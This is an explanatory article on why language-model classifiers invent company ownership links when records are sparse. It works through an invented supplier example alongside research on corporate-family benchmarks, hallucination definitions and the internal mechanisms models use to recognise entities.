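# Invented company relationships in language-model classifiers that work from sparse records

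## An invented acquisition in a company classifier

Businesses and public bodies keep records on other companies, and some now sort those records with large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many of these records contain little information. When a record doesn't contain enough to determine its category, the model may supply a missing fact itself and choose the category based on it. That fact may be false, such as an owner the company never had or a takeover that never happened.

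This example is invented, as are all its names. A purchasing department wants to know which of its suppliers are independent and which belong to a larger group. Its record for one supplier, Tarnwick Controls Ltd, contains a name, a web domain and a country, but the description and parent company fields are blank. The department sends the record to a language model and asks for a short reason followed by one of three labels: INDEPENDENT, SUBSIDIARY or INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE. The model outputs the reason that Tarnwick, founded in 1987, "was acquired by Oberhaus Group in 2021", followed by the label SUBSIDIARY. The acquisition never happened. Tarnwick's founders started the company in 1994 and still own it.

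Nothing in the record points to Oberhaus or to any other owner, so the right answer was INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE. INDEPENDENT would have matched the facts, but the record does not support that label either, because a blank parent field may mean that no parent exists or that nobody entered one.

### How a language model classifies a company

A classifier takes an input and returns one category, called a label, from a fixed list. Here the input is a record, which is a set of named fields such as company name, web domain, country and description. A record is sparse when its filled fields do not contain enough information to determine the label. Older classifiers learn their task from labelled examples, often thousands, but a general-purpose language model can work from a plain-language description of the task.

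The fields first have to be converted to text. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of screening for kidney disease, compares two formats for patient records, a list of field names and values ("Anemia: Yes") and a few sentences with the same content. In the list format, Tarnwick's record would end with two field names without values. The person writing the prompt could also leave out the empty fields, but then the model would have no indication that the record has a field for a parent company.

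Around the record go the instructions and the labels. The prompt in *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, lists the options under letters and tells the model to answer with exactly one letter and no explanation. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) writes the procedure as

ŷ = arg max p(y | prompt(x)), taken over all y in Y,

where x is the input text, Y the list of labels and ŷ the label that the model returns. The model gives each label a probability in the light of the prompt, and the most probable one wins. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the record is sufficient. Some label always comes out on top, and INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE has to beat the others like any other candidate.

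If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model writes some text z and then the label, and the probability of the whole reply splits in two:

p(z, y | prompt(x)) = p(z | prompt(x)) × p(y | z, prompt(x)).

The invented acquisition can make the label wrong through the second factor. Once z contains a sentence about Oberhaus, the model chooses the label from a text that includes an owner. If the model writes the label before the explanation, that sentence cannot influence the label, although the same false association may still have influenced it without being written down.

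A model may also return a label that is not on the list. According to *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing* (2025), a model assigning industry codes from the North American classification, NAICS, occasionally produced codes that do not exist, such as 17 and 59. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every output except the valid labels, and *The Silent Vote* (2026) calls it the standard mechanism for enforcing output formats. Commercial services offer much the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) promises output that matches a schema the developer supplies, and Google's *Structured outputs* lists classification into predefined categories among the intended uses. The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so a model can still return the valid label SUBSIDIARY for a company that is not a subsidiary.

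Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, argue that models fabricate less often when they choose from a few predefined options than when they write freely. That is hard to dispute for the label itself, since the model has only three to choose from. But restricting the labels doesn't prevent the Tarnwick error, in which the model invents a premise and then picks a listed label that follows from it.

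### Uses, and the part that memory plays

Purchasing departments classify their spending partly to find suppliers they could consolidate. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) describes the coding of purchase lines as the basis for that work, and reports on a commercial product that held 920,927 such lines from three organisations. The classifiers in Gupta's benchmark assign commodity codes and are not prompted language models, so the study does not cover invented owners. But a buyer who wants to consolidate suppliers will also want to know which of them share a parent, which is the question about Tarnwick.

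Ownership matters in sanctions screening because people hide behind shell companies. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and related registers, in which the median entity has only five filled fields. It tested entity matching, which means deciding whether two records describe the same real-world entity. The CORPFAM benchmark addresses a separate question, whether two different companies belong to one corporate family. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) came closer to the layout of the Tarnwick prompt. Three models received a customer record, a sanctions-list entry and a written bank policy, and returned a decision with a reason. All the customers were natural persons, so the study did not test whether models invent a parent company for a customer.

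Central banks, statistical offices and insurers also need industry codes for companies. In *MONETA*, Yüksel, Thiem and colleagues (2026), several of them at the Deutsche Bundesbank, had models sort 1,000 European businesses into 20 sections of NACE, the European Union's industry classification. Every prompt contained the company's name, and most runs added material such as website text or a satellite image. A model that was uncertain could abstain, answering UNK instead of assigning a section.

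In one set of runs the models received only each business's name, and GPT 5 Mini still chose the right section for 62% of the businesses. The names themselves help. One company in the dataset, for example, has *Kieswerk* in its name, which is German for a gravel works. Much of the remaining accuracy presumably came from parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from training without consulting a source. Yüksel and colleagues suspect this too, because they included only businesses with a website or an entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata, and some of that material may have been in the training data. A small private firm such as Tarnwick would have less material of this kind. The study also scored only industry labels and did not count invented owners.

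Some researchers explicitly ask models for parametric knowledge. In one test condition, *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) gave models only a company's name and asked them to predict its activities under the EU's sustainable-finance taxonomy. One prompt in *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) goes further, asking the model to write a factual description of an organisation in 250 to 300 words, based on its name, for use in industry coding. This is an easy way to fill a thin record for a company that appears often in training data, but for Tarnwick, asking for 250 words would encourage the model to make things up.

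Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Fill*, studied the related problem of filling blank cells in tables and separated recall from inference. A model can recall the winner of a past Super Bowl, and it can calculate a candidate's missing vote share because the percentages in the row add up to 100. Tarnwick's parent field can't be calculated from the other fields, and models tend to either miss or make up niche facts such as a small firm's owner. The researchers want a system to be exactly right in such cases or to abstain, and they note that off-the-shelf language models tend to guess overconfidently.

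### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers call this kind of output hallucination, but they disagree on what the word covers. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of programs that summarise news articles, drew a distinction that much later work has kept. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain. Tarnwick's acquisition is extrinsic, because a blank parent field contains nothing to contradict. If the field had read "none", the same sentence would have contradicted the record, and a simple comparison would have caught it.

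An addition can also be true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article that mentions only a "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The summary is correct but unfaithful, in the strict sense that the article does not support it.

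The two studies disagree about how often unsupported additions are wrong. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic additions were wrong. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and other entities in 800 summaries and found 441 that were unsupported but true and 421 that they classed as unsupported and untrue, a nearly even split. Cao and colleagues studied a different model and counted single entities, whereas the earlier study marked stretches of text. They also classed an entity as untrue if they could find nothing online either way, a rule that would tend to misclassify true claims about small private companies. Neither figure is a good guide to how often a classifier invents an owner. Both studies do show that a claim can be absent from the source without being false, so support and truth need separate checks.

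Other papers define hallucination differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), hallucinations are plausible falsehoods, so a true statement cannot be one. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) includes correct statements if nothing in the training data supports them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also judges output against the training data and the input, so an outdated answer that the model learned correctly does not count. Its example of something that does count is similar to the Tarnwick claim: a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has one category for made-up information about real entities, "fictional attribution", and another for made-up entities. Which one fits the Tarnwick claim depends on whether Oberhaus Group exists.

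Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that all definitions of hallucination share one structure and differ in three choices that often go unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For Tarnwick, the truth is the company's actual ownership on a given date, and the model has access to the record. The purchasing department never made the third choice, which here is whether the model may use its memory where the record is blank. A false claim from memory is a violation either way, but a correct one is a violation only if the model must keep to the record.

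A company classifier's claim is unsupported if neither the record nor any other supplied source backs it, though it may still be true. From here on, "hallucination" means an unsupported claim that is also false. An invented relationship is a hallucination that links two named entities, for example by acquisition or ownership.

### Support and truth

Crossing the two properties gives four cases. The table varies the facts of the Tarnwick example to fill each of them.

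| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The record supports it** | The parent field names Oberhaus Group, which owns Tarnwick. | The parent field names Oberhaus Group, which sold Tarnwick last year. |
| **The record does not support it** | The field is blank. Oberhaus did buy Tarnwick, and the model recalls it. | The field is blank. Oberhaus never bought Tarnwick, and the model invents the deal. |

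When the record is out of date, the model has copied it accurately and the error is in the data. The two cases with a blank field are harder to handle because the model's replies can be identical, so nobody can tell from the record and the reply whether the link is real.

Further research can distinguish a real acquisition from an invented one. If Oberhaus really bought Tarnwick, there should be a filing or an announcement, and the model's claim is a useful lead that the department can follow to find that evidence. If the model invented the deal, a search will find nothing, or will find the founders' names in a company register. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Telling the model to use only the record would, if the model obeyed, remove the invented owner, but it would also remove every correct recollection, and for well-known companies those may be most of the useful information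 the model can provide.

But a true claim does not always come from the training data. A model that tends to attach small engineering firms to large groups will sometimes be right by luck, which is no reason to trust its next answer. Information from the training data can also be out of date. Suppose Oberhaus bought Tarnwick in 2021 and sold it in 2024, after the model's training data ended. Bang and colleagues would not call the claim that Oberhaus owns Tarnwick a hallucination, but it is unsupported and now false, and it produces the same wrong label.

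### The founding year

The model's reply about Tarnwick also gave a false founding year, 1987. The record does not support that year, so by the definition above it is as much a hallucination as the acquisition. But the acquisition is the only justification for the SUBSIDIARY label, because a company's age has no bearing on whether it has a parent.

In the constructed example, the acquisition is an output-altering hallucination, an invented claim that changes the classifier's label. The year is an explanatory embellishment, an invented detail that does not affect the label. A reviewer who counts false statements would record two errors, but only the acquisition puts Tarnwick in the wrong category.

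A real classifier's explanation alone does not show which kind of error occurred, because the stated reason may not be what produced the label. In Huyut's sanctions test, one of the three models, qwen3.8-flash-next, wrongly cleared 24 listed persons, and for 17 of them its own assessments of the name and date of birth should have led to the opposite decision. A company classifier could likewise mention Oberhaus but choose SUBSIDIARY for some other reason, perhaps because the name resembles those of subsidiaries in its training data. To find out, someone has to remove or change the claim and see whether the label changes.

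## What a sparse company record can establish

The filled fields in Tarnwick's record are its name, web domain and country. For many real companies, fields like these don't show who owns the company. If Tarnwick's did, the invented acquisition would be a reading error that a more careful model could avoid.

A company's country is consistent with thousands of possible owners. Its domain is more promising, because a subsidiary's web address sometimes includes the name of its group. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked four language models whether a given domain belonged to a given brand. For each of 36 brands that phishing attacks often imitate, they tested up to 50 domains that the brand owned and up to 50 that it did not. The wording of a domain is a poor guide to who owns it. For example, a domain that joins "google" and "web" with a hyphen looks like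 a fraudster's registration, but it belongs to Google.

Given only the domain and the brand's name, no model scored above 0.37 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses true links or accepts false ones. Scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.86 when the models could also look up WHOIS data, which can show the organisation that registered a domain. The models were two versions each of Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet. They are no longer among the strongest, but a stronger model can't get the missing registration information from a domain either.

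The models' errors were mostly the opposite of the Tarnwick error. Without the lookup, the models answered "no" for at least 74% of the domains that the brands did own. So the study is evidence that a domain is rarely enough to establish ownership, but it did not measure invented acquisitions.

### Names with nothing in common

The only evidence left is the company's name. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, built the CORPFAM benchmark to measure how often names reveal a corporate family. Suppliers that register for US federal contracts report their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. Gupta used the complete contract archive for the 2025 fiscal year, which has 6,638,350 award rows and 104,459 distinct entities. Of the entities that reported a parent, 86.3% named themselves, which is the correct entry for a company without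 a corporate parent. That left 14,288 links to a different entity, or 13,716 after Gupta removed some that looked wrong or led to governments.

Each link gives a pair of records, one for the subsidiary and one for its parent. For every linked pair, Gupta added three unlinked ones, in which a subsidiary appears with the parent of a different family. The result is 54,864 pairs over 10,307 families, in three groups:

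- In identical pairs, the two names are the same apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. They make up 55.0% of the linked pairs.
- In visible pairs, the names differ but share at least one distinctive word, which excludes legal forms and stock terms such as "Holdings". They make up 21.5%.
- In invisible pairs, the names share no distinctive word. They make up the remaining 23.5%.

Blue Aerospace LLC belongs to HEICO Corp, but a reader cannot tell this from their names. The same would be true of Oberhaus and Tarnwick if Oberhaus really had bought Tarnwick.

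Gupta tested five ways of comparing the names. The table gives their recall, the percentage of truly linked pairs that each method accepted.

| Method | Identical | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overlap of distinctive words | 99.2 | 43.5 | 0.0 |
| Similarity of the character sequence | 100.0 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Overlap of three-character fragments, weighted by rarity | 100.0 | 49.9 | 4.2 |
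| Sentence embeddings (MiniLM) | 100.0 | 64.3 | 4.7 |

The zeros in the last column follow from the definition of the group, since a method that looks for shared words can't find any links there. The embedding result is more informative because MiniLM, a small neural network that gives texts with related meanings similar lists of numbers, could in principle have connected two names that share no word. It found 4.7% of the invisible links.

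Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a program that accepted every pair would score 100% in all three groups. Gupta set each method's threshold on separate data to balance missed links against false ones, and at those thresholds about 89% or more of the accepted pairs were real links.

A shared word can also mislead a matcher. MiniLM accepted almost none of the unlinked pairs that Gupta drew at random, but it accepted 6.5% of the unlinked pairs whose names shared a distinctive word. This percentage is a false match rate, the share of truly unrelated pairs that a matcher accepts as linked. These false matches are the closest CORPFAM comes to the Tarnwick error, but they differ from it because the matcher only accepted owners that the benchmark had proposed.

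None of the five methods is a language model that someone can prompt with a question. Gupta did not test, and makes no claim about, whether such models have already learned the links. HEICO's filings are on the open web, so a large model may well have learned that the company owns Blue Aerospace. If so, the answer would come from its training, and the record would have supplied only the name that prompted it.

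### Missing candidates and missing addresses

A matcher can only classify the pairs it is given. The full list of award recipients has 114,230 entities, which makes about 6.5 billion possible pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Matching systems therefore start with a step that takes little compute and proposes candidate pairs. Gupta tried seven versions of this step, which looked for features such as shared words, similar sounds, the same postcode or city, or nearby embeddings. Each version proposed fewer than 3% of the invisible links. Together they proposed 13 million pairs but still missed 93.2% of the invisible links. No improvement to the matcher could recover those links, and Gupta concludes that the evidence has to come from outside the records, for example from ownership filings.

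The Tarnwick prompt offers even less, because it contains one record and no list of possible parents.

Adding fields such as addresses and phone numbers would be of limited help. Only 608 of the 10,307 parents in CORPFAM (5.9%) appear as award recipients, and the archive has no address or phone number for the rest, so only 7.5% of the test pairs have these details for both companies. Gupta argues that a better data feed would not close this gap, because a holding company has no operations to record. A holding company does have a registered office, but the address is often that of a law firm or an agent, so it would seldom help identify a subsidiary.

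Among true invisible pairs with an address for both companies, only 10.0% shared the same one, and the rates were lower in the other two groups. Gupta also trained a simple statistical model on address, location and phone features. It scored an F1 of 59.9 out of 100 on the invisible pairs, compared with 59.4 for answering "yes" to every pair.

In an early version of the benchmark, a trained model seemed to do much better, scoring 88 on invisible pairs. Gupta then noticed that the unlinked pairs all consisted of two subsidiaries. Parents usually lacked an address, so the model had learned to treat a blank address as a sign of a link, without learning anything about who owned whom.

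### How far a weak clue goes

A clue that does not settle ownership can still change its probability, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | owner) / P(evidence | not owner).

Suppose that, before anyone reads the record, the probability that Oberhaus owns Tarnwick is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. That is a generous estimate for a firm picked without a reason, since it would fit a parent that owns about 104 of the 104,459 entities in Gupta's archive.

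Suppose the description field had contained text that was 20 times as likely if Oberhaus owned the company as if it did not. The text might mention a niche product whose makers Oberhaus often buys, for example. The odds of ownership would then be 20 to 999, a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%. To bring the probability to 50%, the text would have to be 999 times as likely if Oberhaus owned the company.

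The real record has a blank parent field instead. If the department's staff leave the field blank equally often for owned and independent companies, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. If they tend to fill it in when they know of a parent, the blank lowers the probability a little.

The label depends on the broader question of whether Tarnwick has any parent at all. Based on general figures, INDEPENDENT is the more likely answer. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) covers more than 3.2 million holders of the legal entity identifier, an international code for companies and other organisations. Of these, 89% reported no direct parent under the system's definition, 8% reported one, and for 3% the information was not public. In a population like that, a classifier that always answered INDEPENDENT would be right about nine times in ten, but it would miss every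 subsidiary the purchasing department is looking for.

### Errors in the ownership data

Registries contain mistakes too. According to *Defense Procurement* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, suppliers enter their own ownership details when they register for federal contracts, and for most purchases nobody verifies them. A sceptic could therefore suspect that many of CORPFAM's invisible links are data-entry errors.

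Gupta checked this against Exhibit 21, the list of subsidiaries that companies attach to their annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The check covered 1,575 links and 160 filings, and confirmed 64.2% of the invisible links, 90.0% of the visible ones and 95.9% of the identical ones. With randomly swapped parents, the rate for invisible links fell to 0.16%. A harder control, which used the wrong parent whose filing was closest in length, gave 5.79%. Coincidence can't explain the 64.2%, so most of the invisible links that Gupta checked are real.

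The other 35.8% may still be true. Companies may leave minor subsidiaries off the list, and Gupta's software extracted more text from some filings than from others. *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues) found that omissions were uncommon overall but more likely for subsidiaries in tax havens. Individual companies can omit far more. The Tax Justice Network (2014) quotes a paper that found that 98% of Google's subsidiaries and 99% of Oracle's disappeared from their lists between 2009 and 2010, although at least 65% of the missing companies were still active.

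The federal registry is also internally inconsistent. Gupta compared its bulk archive with a service that returns one entity at a time. Both listed a parent other than the entity itself for 248 entities, but for 46 of these (18.5%) the two parents were substantively different. Some of the companies had changed hands between the two snapshots, some registrations lagged behind a completed acquisition, and some entries were wrong. The 18.5% may be a little high, because Gupta counted two parents as different when their names shared no distinctive word, which could include a parent that had been renamed.

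Another 264 entities had a parent in one view and none in the other. For a classifier like the purchasing department's, these matter more than the 46 with two different recorded parents, which are SUBSIDIARY either way, because the label for the 264 may depend on which view someone consults.

Some entries were plainly absurd, such as one that listed a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities. Gupta could not remove such cases automatically, because a rule that flagged dissimilar names would also remove real conglomerates such as Berkshire Hathaway. Gupta instead inspected 28 large families by hand and excluded eight. Most of the excluded links were invisible ones, but the exclusions don't explain the low recall on invisible pairs, because the best recall without any exclusions was even lower, at 0.9%.

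### When a model's claim counts as false

These errors affect any count of invented owners. If a model copied the parents of those 248 entities exactly from one view of the registry, and a researcher checked its answers against the other view, the researcher would record 46 wrong owners even though the model had invented none of them.

Part of the difficulty is that a subsidiary's parent can change. In the service that returns single entities, 1,065 of 4,424 subsidiary records listed more than one parent over time, and one listed nine. A researcher who checks only the latest entry could mistake an outdated answer for an invented one.

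Definitions of a parent company also differ. Manolova (2025) explains in *Transforming Data into Opportunities* that in the identifier system, a parent is a company that includes the other in its consolidated accounts. Under US procurement rules, the test is who owns or controls the supplier, and shared management or family interests can be signs of control. Two firms run by one family could therefore be parent and subsidiary under the procurement rules but unrelated under the accounting test.

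For small private firms, there may be no good record to check. GAO found that the United States has no national register of company ownership and that most states collect very little ownership information. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that American companies will no longer have to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, and that the government will delete what US persons had already reported. A report would not have listed a corporate parent like Oberhaus as a beneficial owner, but finding the founders' names in it would have been evidence against a takeover.

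A researcher therefore needs a third category, besides true and false, for claims that the available sources neither confirm nor contradict. Counting such claims as false, as Cao and colleagues did in their study of summaries, would overstate the rate of invention.

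## How a model produces an owner for an unfamiliar company

Tarnwick's record can't show who owns the company, but the model named an owner. Researchers try to explain errors like this by examining what a model computes between reading a name and writing an answer. They have tested models on musicians, films, trivia questions and some companies, but none of them counted invented acquisitions in a company classifier, so applying their findings to Tarnwick gives only a hypothesis.

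### From a name to an answer

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them, partly through attention, which copies information from one token's vector to another's.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model completes a simple factual sentence. When the text mentions Miles Davis, the early layers add facts about him, such as his instrument and birthplace, to the vector at the last token of his name. By about the middle layer, that vector holds the information the model needs to answer. The later layers then select the fact that completes the sentence.

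For Tarnwick, the early layers would add little. They might still encode that "Ltd" marks a company and that "Controls" suggests industrial equipment. The resulting vector would describe a typical small engineering firm and contain nothing specific to Tarnwick.

### A relation as a linear map

The later step can be surprisingly simple. In the relation "plays the instrument", for example, Miles Davis is a subject and the trumpet is the object. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a linear map, which multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, could replace everything the model does between the subject's vector and the answer. They estimated each relation's map from eight examples and tested it on other subjects. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map led to the same first token as the full model for most subjects. They mainly tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model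 from 2021.

The researchers could also invert the instrument map to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". For almost every relation, edits of this kind succeeded more often than the map's predictions matched the model's answers. This is evidence that the model uses something like the map for these relations.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suspected that this shortcut can lead a model to invent answers. A map gives an output for any input, so a model that relies on one can name an instrument for a musician who doesn't exist. Without a map, the model would have to rely on what it has learned about the subject. If it has learned nothing, it should be more likely to decline to answer.

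To test the idea, they needed a measure of how linear each relation is. They ran models on questions about real subjects followed by the recorded answers, and took the subject's vector s from a middle layer and the object's vector o from a late one. On three quarters of the pairs, they fitted the map

ô = W s + b,

where ô is the predicted object vector, and W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. The fit chooses the W and b that minimise

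Σ ‖o − (W s + b)‖² + λ‖W‖², with λ = 1.

The sum is the squared prediction error, and the other term penalises large entries in W. Each relation has fewer training pairs than the vectors have dimensions, so without the penalty infinitely many maps would fit the training pairs equally well.

On the remaining quarter of the pairs, Lu and colleagues calculated a cosine-improvement score:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)].

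The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score therefore measures how much closer the map brings the subject's vector to the direction of the right answer. For example, if the cosine rises from 0.05 to 0.85, the score is 0.80.

If an unknown subject's vector equals the average of the training subjects' vectors, the fit maps it exactly to the average of the training answers. Suppose a model had a similar map for ownership, and Tarnwick's vector was close to that of a typical engineering firm. The output would be close to the vectors of typical owners of such firms, and the model could easily produce a name that sounds like an industrial group.

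### Questions about subjects that don't exist

For the other half of the test, Lu and colleagues built SyntHal, a set of questions about made-up subjects, typically of the form "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" It covers 15 relations with 200 subjects each. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 prompts, all of them about superheroes. The right response is always to decline, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination, even a hedged one. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the responses, and its labels matched a human check on all 200 sampled cases.

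All four models tested, each with seven or eight billion parameters, invented answers more often for the more linear relations. The table gives the correlation between Δcos and the hallucination rate under the main instruction, which was to answer with a single short phrase. It also gives the average hallucination rate under that instruction and two alternatives.

| Model | Correlation | Invented: "single short phrase" | Invented: no instruction | Invented: told to admit not knowing |
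|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Tarnwick's prompt falls between these conditions because it asked for a short reason, which encourages a definite statement, but also offered INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE as a label. Without any instruction, the link with linearity held in three of the models, while Llama invented too few answers for a meaningful correlation.

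Larger models showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion. Their rates of invented answers were 64% and 68%, compared with 48% for the smallest Mistral model. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to a classifier built today.

The result is a correlation across relations, with only 15 data points per model. For Gemma, resampling the relations gave a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.95 for the correlation. Another possible explanation is that a relation with few possible answers, such as the continent of a landmark, is both easier to fit with a map and easier to guess. Lu and colleagues tried six sets of controls for the range of answers. Linearity still predicted hallucination in five of them, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they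 controlled for the effective number of answers (p = 0.09). They did not intervene on the maps inside the models, and they leave the causal question open.

### Product makers, chief executives and owners

Among their examples, Lu and colleagues give a linearity score of 0.92 for the company that developed a product and 0.62 for a company's chief executive, but they don't say which model these scores come from. When asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, a real product that attaches flashes to cameras, a model answered with a real company, Nike, presumably because of the word "shoe". When asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems, an invented company, a model gave the name of an invented person, Golan Vekstein.

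The same contrast appeared in a larger sample. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 answers about real subjects that did not match the recorded answers. Of these, 80.9% were plausible, meaning that they named something real and of the right type. This share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82.

None of SyntHal's 15 relations covers a company's owner, parent or acquirer. They include companies' chief executives and headquarters, the makers of products, and facts about people, landmarks, stars and superheroes. A question about Tarnwick's owner resembles the chief-executive question because both are about a company, and the product question because the answer to both is a company.

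The evidence is mixed on how linear the ownership relation would be. The score for product makers suggests that a relation can be highly linear even if its answers are companies. But Hernandez and colleagues found their worst fits among relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The researchers suspect that there are too many possible names for a linear map at a single layer. Their test was also stricter than Δcos, which only measures direction, because it required the same first token as the full model.

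Ownership may not behave like a single relation. Lu and colleagues found that one map for product makers suited some products much better than others, and that separate maps for car makers and software firms did slightly better. Something similar could happen with subsidiaries. When a subsidiary's name shares a distinctive word with its parent's, a model could use that word to connect the two, but many of the linked companies in CORPFAM have no such word in common.

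If ownership is highly linear, SyntHal's pattern suggests that models would often invent an owner, usually by naming a real group. If it is less linear, the pattern suggests more refusals, and more non-existent groups among the remaining answers. Non-existent groups would be easier to catch, because a search for their names would find nothing.

### Recognising a name

A model that can name an owner for any company needs a way to withhold an answer when it has no information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of such a mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

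The researchers first sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then found one component that was active almost only on known names and another active almost only on unknown ones. For example, the unknown-name component responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

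To find out whether these components affect answers, the researchers changed the model's vectors as it ran:

x_new = x + α d,

where x is the original vector, d is the component's direction and α sets the strength. They asked the two-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-name component raised refusals to almost 100%. Removing its direction from the model's weights cut them sharply. Strengthening the known-name component reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could change individual answers. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and with the component strengthened it made up an answer.

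These interventions were strong, using vectors about twice as long as the model's own, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments also suggest that the signal works by limiting the retrieval of facts. Strengthening the unknown-name component made later layers attend less to the name, and they normally use that attention to retrieve facts about it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to have a related mechanism. Its refusal components seem to be active by default, and components for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When researchers strengthened the known-answer components during a question about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it named a seemingly random sport instead of declining to answer.

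This suppression can misfire without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku recognised him but could not recall a paper by him, and it named a famous deep-learning paper he did not write. The components for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

The same misfire could happen with company records, because the name may be familiar to the model even if the owner is not. A mid-sized supplier that appears in many trade directories could be familiar enough to suppress a refusal, even if the model has learned nothing about who owns it. Tarnwick is more obscure, so a misfire there would need another cause, perhaps a resemblance to a better-known company. Ferrando and colleagues did not test company names, so even the first step of this account is unconfirmed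 for classifiers.

Asking the model whether it recognises the company would not be a reliable check. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown subject, it leaned towards "yes".

### Real and made-up corporations

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, looked for signals of familiarity in eight relations, including where a corporation was founded and where it is headquartered. Another relation, "[X] is owned by [Y]", is closer to the Tarnwick question than anything in SyntHal, although X is a product and not a company.

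The researchers studied Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Its training data is public, so they could check samples of it to find out whether a name had appeared in training. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main part of the data, and the median made-up name appeared at most twice.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the vector at the last token of a name, to tell real names from made-up ones. With models above two billion parameters, it scored over 0.9 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real name above a random made-up one. Its results were weakest for people's places of birth and death, so corporations and products were not the hardest cases. A single language model wrote all the made-up names. The researchers asked it for names with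 similar backgrounds to the real ones, but the made-up names may still have shared patterns that helped the probe detect them.

The study's title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers say as much as is useful but only what they have grounds for. A speaker who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born could give the less specific answer "Australia" instead of "Victoria". The Pythia models rarely did this and named specific places for both real and made-up people, even though the models' vectors distinguished the two groups.

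Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to specific but wrong endings and to vague but correct ones, such as "his hometown". The smaller models gave the vague endings higher probability, while the larger models favored the specific ones. More background on the subject in the prompt strengthened the tendency toward specific endings. The paper discusses these results mainly for people and places, and shows the corporate results only as graphs in an appendix. The Pythia models also lack the training that teaches chat models to decline to answer, so a deployed classifier may behave better.

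The model's vectors might mark Tarnwick as an unfamiliar name while the model still writes "Oberhaus Group" as its owner. Of the three labels available, only INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE lets the model decline to answer. If the effect of added background carries over to companies, filling in the description field could make an invented owner more likely, unless the description includes information about ownership.

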